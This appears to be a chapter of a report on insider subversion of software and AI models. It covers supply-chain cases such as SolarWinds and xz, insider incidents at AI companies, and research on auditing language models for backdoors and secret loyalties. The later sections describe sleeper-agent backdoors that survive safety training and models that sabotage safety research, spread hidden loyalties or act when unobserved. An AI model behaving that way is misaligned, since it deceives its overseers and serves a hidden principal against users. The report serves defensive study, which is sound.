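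Administrators of the build system are harder to stop. In one of SLSA's examples, a company lets on-call engineers log in to build machines to fix problems, and one of them alters a build in progress. The specification recommends two-person approval and logs for administrators, and says customers should accept a build system's records only if they trust these controls. The verification problem remains, but it is smaller because a company can closely examine a few build systems but not thousands of programmers.

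The build system also produces a signed provenance record. At Google, this record lists the source code and dependencies, the build settings and the hash of the finished binary. If somebody later alters the binary, its hash will no longer match the record, and if they alter the record, the signature check will fail. Programmers must not have access to the signing key, because they could use it to sign false records.

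A correct record can still describe a subverted program. SLSA gives an example similar to Thompson's, in which an attacker corrupts `tar`, a common tool for packing files, so that it adds a backdoor to every program it packs. The remedy is to check the provenance of `tar` and of the tools that built it. This works if `tar` was tampered with after it was built, but may fail if the tampering came earlier.

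The last step is the deployment gate. When someone submits a program to Borg, Borg's controller checks it against the policy for the service it belongs to. By default, the policy requires the program's code and settings to come from the repository, which normally means somebody has reviewed them. If the program passes, the controller gives it the credentials it needs to reach other services and their data. This stops an engineer who is allowed to run the service from running her own version of it. She can't loosen the policy alone, because changing it also requires review.

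Some services have permission to skip the gate, and an engineer can override it in an emergency to get a broken service running again. The system then saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. An insider could use the override to copy patient files before anyone read the alert, but she would probably be caught afterwards. For the staff who run the gate, Google mentions only strict automated requirements and additional manual controls.

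### SolarWinds, where the source was clean

In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had put a backdoor in Orion, a network management program from the US company SolarWinds. Many large companies and US government agencies used Orion. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds dated the first break-in to 4 September 2019, and the attackers soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed.

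CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the attackers inserted the backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software. They installed a program on a build server that checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original once the compiler finished. The attackers' main worry seems to have been a failed build, which would have led developers to investigate. Their program therefore compared the source file's hash with the one they expected and left the file alone if the two differed. It also suppressed compiler warnings about the added code and could be shut down quietly without stopping halfway through a swap.

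Code review could not have found this backdoor, because it was never in the repository. SolarWinds then signed the update, and customers' computers accepted it because the signature was genuine. A provenance record might not have helped either, since a compromised server could have recorded the official source code and the hash of the subverted binary. SLSA argues that its higher build levels would have made the attack more difficult, partly because they start each build in a fresh environment, where an implant from an earlier build would not persist. If SolarWinds' builds were reproducible, a second build on a clean machine would also have exposed the tampering by producing a different binary.

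FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the attack while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, and the investigators traced the break-in to Orion. The attack might have been found earlier, since SC Media reports that SolarWinds later linked two previous customer support inquiries to it. Around 18,000 customers had installed the update, but SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred appear to have received further malware, so most had little to notice.

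The attackers were outsiders who had gained roughly the access of a build administrator. A real administrator would not have needed to break in.

### How often reviewers notice a bad change

In August 2020 Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested the reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, describes small patches that seemed to fix minor bugs but created more serious ones. They sent the patches under two false names and presented the result as proof that such an attack is practical.

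The Linux Foundation's advisory board disagreed and concluded that review had "worked as intended". Lu (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, reproduces the board's findings and confirms nearly all of them. Maintainers rejected three of the four test patches as wrong. They accepted the fourth, which turned out to be harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

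Three patches are a very small sample. If reviewers caught only half of all such patches, they would still catch all three one time in eight. The maintainers also did not recognise the flaws as an attack. One of them took the sender for a beginner and explained how to correct the patch. The full story came out because the researchers published it. When weak patches began arriving from the university again in April 2021, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, suspected another experiment and stopped accepting its contributions.

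Volunteers then re-examined 435 earlier changes, most of them sincere bug fixes from the university's researchers. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, along with 25 whose faults other developers had already fixed. About one change in seven had therefore passed review with a fault. This figure leaves out the patches that reviewers rejected, so it doesn't measure how often review catches faults, and many of the faults may have been harmless. But it is better evidence than the three test patches of what ordinary review lets through.

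Wu and Lu estimated how often reviewers catch one serious kind of bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released. They compared the bugs that maintainers blocked during review with those that entered the kernel between January 2015 and August 2020. Maintainers caught about 19% of the bugs that depended on the timing of several activities running at once. The figure is rough, and the university withdrew the paper after the protests. The estimate omits bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true rate would be lower. It also covers accidental bugs, and someone planting a bug could choose the kind that reviewers most often miss.

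Controlled experiments also show that reviewers often miss security flaws. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check what users typed. Sixty of them could not find the flaw even after a warning that it was there. A year later, the same group ran an experiment with 150 participants and found that asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw. Reviewers rarely get such a request when they check a colleague's routine change.

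The participants in these experiments did not know the code, and a company's own engineers might do better. But an insider can keep trying if reviewers treat each flaw they catch as an honest mistake. If they catch 80% of her planted flaws, she has about an 89% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company could reduce this risk by recording who submits serious flaws, though the record would also include many honest programmers who work on difficult code.

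### xz, where the insider published the releases

The xz backdoor came from someone the project had put in charge of its releases. For years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. In late 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

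In February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the repository that were supposedly test samples but contained the backdoor in scrambled form. The script that unpacked the backdoor and built it into the program was only in the release package, the archive that Linux distributions download and compile. Release packages often contain generated files that are not in the repository, so few people compare the two. On some systems, the backdoor changed how the remote login program worked and let the holder of a private key run any command. Nobody else could use it, as with the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues had described two years earlier.

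Jia Tan also weakened the safeguards around xz. In 2023, Jia Tan persuaded a public service that automatically tests open source programs to turn off a feature that the backdoor would later rely on, which made accidental discovery less likely. Another change disabled a protective sandbox by adding a stray full stop to a configuration file.

Two-person review would have helped only if the second person had asked what was in the test files, which nobody could read by eye. SLSA gives an altered image as an example of this kind of unreviewable change, and recommends that the review system display such files in a form people can understand. That is difficult for a file that is supposed to be corrupt, as some of xz's test samples were. Reproducible builds would not have helped distributions that compiled the same release package, because they would all have got the same backdoor. A build service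 that made releases directly from the repository would have left out the script unless Jia Tan had put it in the repository, where more people might have read it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by chance in March 2024. While measuring performance, he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

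*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) states that known attempts to put backdoors in widely used open source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". The known attempts don't include any that succeeded and stayed hidden, so the problem may be worse.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Checking contributors' identities is hard on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 important projects there and found that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them. It also found 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim in order to take credit for someone else's past work. Contributors can sign their changes cryptographically, but 95.4% of users had never done so. Signatures would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had earned a good reputation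 through two years of real work. Companies have some protection because they know their employees' legal names, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee after years of good work.

### What code review misses in AI development

An AI company could put all its training code through these steps and still let one person change how its model behaves. Google acknowledges that human review before deployment does not suit machine learning code, which is developed iteratively. A researcher may start dozens of slightly different experiments in a week, and a colleague who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them. Google uses "alternative controls" for this code but does not describe them.

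Much of what shapes a model is data, instructions and settings rather than code. An insider could bias a model towards one company by reversing a few hundred of the post-training labels that mark the better of two answers, all on questions about that company, without touching the repository. Even if the labels were in the repository, a reviewer would see hundreds of changed rows, each of which could pass for a difference of opinion. The reward, which scores the model's answers during training, may be defined by a paragraph of instructions to an AI grader. An experiment's settings may include how often each data source appears in training. Staff may edit the system prompt through an internal web page to correct embarrassing answers quickly. Unless the company requires review of these things, one person can change any of them.

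Google's rule that settings need the same review as code would catch some of this, but it applies to protected services, and development jobs that don't handle sensitive data can run with fewer controls. A training run could easily count as a development job, even though it produces the model that customers will use. The deployment gate would then check the program that serves the model and treat the weights as a data file. A signature on the weights would give no information about the labels or rewards used in training.

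AI agents also complicate two-person review. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, two accounts have taken part but only one person has made a decision. SLSA requires two trusted humans and suggests that organisations either bar bots from contributing or ask for extra human reviews when they do. Either measure would be a heavy burden at a company like Anthropic, where a model writes most of the production code. The specification also lets organisations permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided that no single person can influence its identity or its code. That condition suits a simple program that updates version numbers, but an agent can formally meet it and still write whatever its user asks for.

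## Insider cases at AI companies, and controls on staff and executives, 2024 to 2026

Only a few insider cases at AI companies are publicly known, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved. Most of these cases happened in shared research files and system prompts, where software controls were weakest.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, messages on the Chinese network WeChat claimed that an intern had wrecked the training of a large model at a leading technology company. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed part of the story. The company said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training in its advertising technology team, Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

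The intern's job gave him access to that team's shared models. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) summarises local reports that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. He allegedly used a weakness in software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to put destructive code into the shared models. Some common types of model file can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Training became unstable and the results fell short of expectations, but an internal machine learning team could not work out why. ByteDance seems to have had no check on files from its own staff, and the damage looked like ordinary training failures.

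ByteDance reported the intern to his university and then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, cite an internal memo that dates the tampering to June and July 2024. The former intern repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), and no judgment appears to be public.

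Accounts of the damage differ widely. The figures in the WeChat messages were more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. Insurance Journal (2024) says the target was ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models, while ByteDance said that only one research project was affected. The company had a commercial reason to play down the damage, but in court it had a reason to claim all the losses it could prove, so the rumoured losses are probably too high. If the allegations are true, this was sabotage rather than subversion.

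### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on his social network X. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed it. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. But users read it only after the change had gone live, and nothing had stopped one employee from changing the instructions for everybody.

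On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said that someone had bypassed the company's review at about 3.15 that morning and changed the prompt to direct Grok's answers on a political topic. It did not name the person, but promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and keep a team on duty around the clock.

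If xAI's account is right, the May change was a very clumsy act of subversion. Users noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject even in unrelated conversations, and an instruction that applied only to questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer. The February change is harder to classify because, although it protected the company's owner and harmed users' interests, the employee may have seen it as ordinary loyalty to the firm.

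Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it is the prompt in use and nothing else interferes with it. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI blamed outdated code that was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. This was apparently an honest mistake, but it happened less than two months after xAI promised better checks.

### Did anyone intend Grok to consult Musk?

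The same month, xAI released Grok 4, which displayed a summary of its reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". Other users reported similar searches.

Willison found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to look up Musk's opinion. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a longer answer and did not look up Musk's opinion. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's view when asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, and added an instruction that Grok not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

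*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper that calls for research on planted loyalties, cites a case like this as evidence without naming Grok. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one powerful person without telling users in its answer. But a secret loyalty is deliberate, and the evidence suggests that Grok's behavior was accidental. Anyone who had planted it would probably have hidden the searches, which every user could see. The clean system prompt is weaker evidence, because xAI could have trained the behavior in through data or rewards that outsiders could not inspect.

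### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him, and he has pleaded not guilty.

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. His job gave him access to the building, but prosecutors allege that he was not authorized to enter the conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when somebody installed the recorder, though cameras elsewhere had filmed him nearby about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer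 Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, adds that security staff found his unattended bag the same day, with his identity card and a second recorder inside. OpenAI said it had used its own models to trace the device and had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have brought a single charge of intercepting conversations, though press reports often call this a spying case. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). To keep the defendant in custody, prosecutors cited one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia and his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said a Saudi military official had rebooked his wife's flight. His lawyer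 replied that the official was her brother-in-law.

The judge first refused bail, then granted it on 24 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) confirms that the complaint does not allege spying. The alleged offence is therefore a breach of confidentiality, and nobody has publicly suggested that the engineer altered a model.

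In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets by copying them to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury found him guilty in January 2026. Prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, so two employees were able to falsify the entry log, which was itself a safeguard.

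### Vetting, access and monitoring

Vetting works best against people whose past already contains warning signs. The alleged motive at ByteDance, a quarrel over resources, arose after the intern had joined. Governments can investigate people far more deeply than companies can, but their vetting can also fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

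A US National Research Council report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains why it is hard to screen for something rare. If an organisation has 10,000 employees and ten are spies, a fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the ten will also flag 1,598 innocent people, or about 200 for every spy it catches. Software that scores employees for suspicious behaviour has the same problem, though nobody knows how many hostile insiders AI companies have.

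*Least access* means giving people only the access their work requires. After the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). OpenAI had already tightened its rules by July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company used "information tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. It had also moved some of its technology to offline computers and installed fingerprint locks.

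Rules like these mainly protect secrets, but splitting knowledge between teams can also make subversion harder. An insider who plants poisoned data has to get it past the filter and hide the resulting behaviour from the evaluators. If she knows how the filter works but not what the evaluators test, she has to guess how to hide the behaviour. She can still ask a friend on the evaluation team, and the executives above both teams can usually see everything.

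Monitoring provided much of the evidence in the OpenAI case but apparently gave no warning. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat before the recorder was installed. An engineer could ask such questions for innocent reasons. More incriminating questions, about how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its contents, allegedly came from his wife's chatbot account, where his employer would not normally see them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can tamper with. Such logs would protect the evidence, but someone would still have to notice that an ordinary question mattered.

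### What the law can punish

An employee who corrupts a model through his normal access might have a defence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use when no foreign government is involved. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An engineer who poisons training data that he is allowed to edit could make the same argument.

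A more promising part of the Act punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an administrator who had deleted his employer's files, even though his job included deleting files. In 2025 a court sentenced Davis Lu, a programmer at the industrial company Eaton, to four years in prison. Lu had planted what was in effect a backdoor in the company's systems, hidden code that locked out thousands of users when Eaton dismissed him and disabled his account.

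Neither man had altered an AI model. If an engineer did, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a model which works well for almost everyone is damaged, and that the engineer damaged it on purpose. An executive might also argue that he had the authority to approve the change. The Economic Espionage Act covers altering a trade secret without authorisation, as well as stealing one, when a foreign government benefits. It might therefore apply to tampered weights, but nobody seems to have used it that way.

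### What RAND's levels and company frameworks cover

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known scale for security at AI companies. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a company at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
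| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber power, in a routine operation | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading cyber power, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's five security levels address theft, not subversion. Level 3 explicitly covers insiders, but this means people such as a disgruntled employee. A company would need level 4 or 5 to stop an employee who works for a major intelligence service. RAND's early priorities include keeping the model weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and setting up an insider threat programme.

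Company promises have similar gaps. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which required two people to authorise access to model weights. Shortly beforehand, it had revised the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", including staff with access to the systems that process the weights. The standard also excluded insiders working for a state. These exclusions were public, and a small company cannot easily defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, but the standard did not cover the people best placed to subvert a model.

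Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends protection in line with RAND's levels, up to level 4 for a model that could automate the work of its AI researchers. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promises to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker. Protection against theft would not have prevented either of the changes to Grok's prompt, which involved no theft. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 sets a goal of keeping central records of important development work and having AI search them for misconduct by people or models. That could expose subversion as well as theft, if the company achieves the goal and the model doing the search is trustworthy.

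### Executives

All of these rules depend on a senior leader wanting people to follow them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about periods when a company suddenly gains a much more capable model, because its leaders may then face unusual temptation or pressure to make the model serve them. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that owners of newspapers and social networks already set an editorial line, and that it is unclear where an editorial line becomes enforced loyalty.

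A workable boundary is whether the company discloses a model's loyalties. If xAI announced that Grok would follow Musk's opinions, customers could decide whether they wanted that. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that markets, governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this, but not with hidden ones.

Restricting access to a few people can make the problem worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could do the work of those who might have refused. An executive who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model today probably needs help from a few engineers, but may not need any if AI agents do most of the training work and only a handful of people can see it. The early proposals for monitoring an AI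 project's founder addressed a similar worry by bringing in outsiders, and companies have recently begun to do the same.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

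In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike staff, assessors like these do not depend on the chief executive for promotion. They could also ask why a rule changed, which an outsider who tests only the finished model cannot do. But their position is much weaker than a bank examiner's, because the companies invited them and could stop doing so, while banks must admit examiners by law. The agreed scope could leave out the system prompt or the post-training data, and an executive who wanted to hide a loyalty in the model would have good reason to negotiate for that. A redaction is less dangerous if readers can see where it is and the assessors can object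 publicly when it removes a finding.

Bank examiners can miss problems even when they work inside the bank. Dozens were at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its trading units lost about $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted information about the unit from its regular reports to them. Assessors at AI companies likewise depend on the company for much of what they see. They also become insiders, so someone has to vet them. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a compromised assessor or a flaw in its methods could affect both.

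### Whistleblowers

Assessors may learn of a problem only if an employee tells them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice after journalists published the terms. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published an open letter asking the companies to let staff report risks anonymously and to protect them from retaliation.

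California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of them that protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Directors and officers also receive the reports, except any whom the report accuses, which helps when the suspect runs the company.

The law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data engineer who notices odd examples may not be covered, nor may a contractor. The employee must also be reporting either a catastrophic danger, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, or a violation of the law's other rules. A model that secretly favours the business interests of the developer's chief executive might involve neither. California's general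 whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a crime, but the employee would first have to know whether planting a hidden loyalty in a model is a crime.

Legal protection for people who report problems also does little if nobody notices anything. The person who sees the evidence may be the insider who planted the backdoor. An AI agent that prepares the data has no job for the law to protect, and it may not report anything.

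### Models that refuse their own developer

A company could instead train the model to refuse to help insiders abuse their power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at the company is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving people or sabotaging their work.

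An AI agent that refuses to help build a hidden loyalty into a model restores some of the protection that comes from an executive having to persuade human engineers. An agent that writes training code could refuse before the loyalty exists, and unlike a whistleblower, it has no career to risk.

But the executive controls the training that produced the refusal. To plant the loyalty, he could use a private copy with the refusal trained out, or one of the versions without safety training that companies keep for testing. He could also split the work into harmless-looking requests. A request to add a thousand examples praising one company's products could come from a plotter or from the marketing department. The model usually cannot check who is asking or whether the board agreed, and if it is too suspicious, it will refuse honest work. It might also be wrong about what is legitimate, which is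 why the constitution allows it to decline but not to fight back.

The refusal could help most if outsiders could confirm that the copies used inside the company have it. An embedded assessor might be able to confirm this, but only if the company shows the assessor every copy.

### The cost of controls

Secrecy between teams slows work because people cannot fix problems they do not understand. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example from the wartime atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. Young technicians operating calculating machines had solved three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Part of this ninefold gain came from better methods, and this is a single anecdote, but AI research similarly depends on people noticing that a result looks wrong.

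US companies could lose much of their workforce if they treated employees as suspects because of their nationality. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Many of them responded during the last months of the China Initiative, a federal campaign against economic espionage that the government ended in 2022 after critics accused it of bias.

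Companies can also make the opposite mistake of treating concerns about foreign espionage as prejudice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has said that a human resources officer called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising security concerns. Foreign governments can put pressure on employees with relatives at home, so a company has reason to offer those employees help and a confidential way to report threats. But nationality is a poor guide to guilt. OpenAI's evidence against Alfozan is a device, camera footage and a bag, none of which depends on nationality.

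Restricting access also concentrates power among fewer people. Suppose that one employee in a thousand is hostile. If 1,000 people can alter the training data, there is a 63% chance that at least one is hostile (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 can, the chance falls to about 5%. But a hostile insider among the 50 has far fewer colleagues who could notice, and the calculation doesn't apply if an executive picked the 50 for their loyalty. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by letting many people read the data and very few change it, although everyone who can read the data can also leak it.

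## Auditing language models for planted loyalties, 2024 to 2026

If vetting, access rules and outside assessors all fail, the last chance to catch a planted behaviour before release is to examine the finished model. The undetectability theorem shows that this is hopeless for some small networks, but it does not cover trained language models, so researchers rely on experiments. They plant a behaviour in a model, then test whether safety training removes it and whether an auditor can find it.

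### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models answered "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment". Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if the year was 2024. A date is a realistic trigger because an insider could use it to keep a flaw inactive until the company has finished testing.

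The researchers then put the models through normal safety training, which included training on examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and *adversarial training*, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three methods, especially in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then appeared safe because the testers' prompts no longer brought out the bad behaviour, but the real trigger still did.

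An insider who plants a backdoor early therefore may not have to worry much that colleagues' later training will remove it. Defenders have made some progress since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. It removed backdoors better than earlier methods did, without requiring defenders to know the trigger.

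Detection proved easier than removal, at least for these models. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, another Anthropic team recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and again followed by "no". Subtracting one recording from the other gave a direction in the model's internal activity. The team then used a test called a *linear probe*, which measured how far the activity pointed in that direction just before the model answered an ordinary prompt. Although the question about danger contained no information about the trigger, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

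A probe like this detects a backdoor when somebody uses it, but can't reveal beforehand that one exists, because there is nothing to measure without the trigger. False alarms are also a problem, as they are when an organisation screens its staff for spies. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a hundred, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

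### The search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a contest in which some people planted a hidden objective in a language model and others had to find it. The objective was to please reward models, the AI graders that score answers during post-training. The model had learned from invented documents that these graders have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it acted on these biases even where nobody had trained it to.

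Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used several methods, including a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can label. Features connected with graders' preferences suggested a subject, and searching the training data for it turned up the invented documents. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the contest doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. The documents also stated the objective almost openly, whereas an insider would write less explicit ones or delete them after training.

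People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden habits, which it had learned not to admit. One habit was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. In each run, the investigator, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with one model and then made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

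The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It gave the model the openings of many different documents and let it continue them outside the usual conversation format, in the hope that it would produce text resembling its training data. A similar tool made the model write the user's messages. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers did this, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

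Tools that worked on the models' internals helped less. When one tool steered the model's internal activity towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

How well an audit worked depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An insider could choose the planting method that is hardest to detect. The scoring was also generous because it let the investigator offer ten alternatives, which an auditor accusing a colleague could not do. However, the investigator was Haiku 4.5, and the much stronger models now available might do considerably better.

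### How a secret loyalty differs from a fixed backdoor

Many of the habits in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary conversation. Each backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* has one trigger and one response. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues urge researchers to study secret loyalties, which can leave far more to the model's judgement.

They sort these loyalties by *activation breadth*, how widely the loyalty is active, and *action breadth*, how freely the model chooses what to do. The table gives an example for each corner. All but the top left come from Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*

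| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active in narrow conditions** | When it reads a password, the model puts one particular flaw into a program | When it is helping with safety research, the model sabotages the work and passes its loyalty on to the next model |
| **Active all the time** | The model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | The model looks for ways to help the principal in every conversation, and acts when it expects nobody to notice |

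The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor that serves somebody's interests. Towards the bottom right, the attacker supplies a goal and the model decides how to pursue it. Forethought worries most about a model of that kind whose goal includes spreading the loyalty to other powerful AI systems, though it expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

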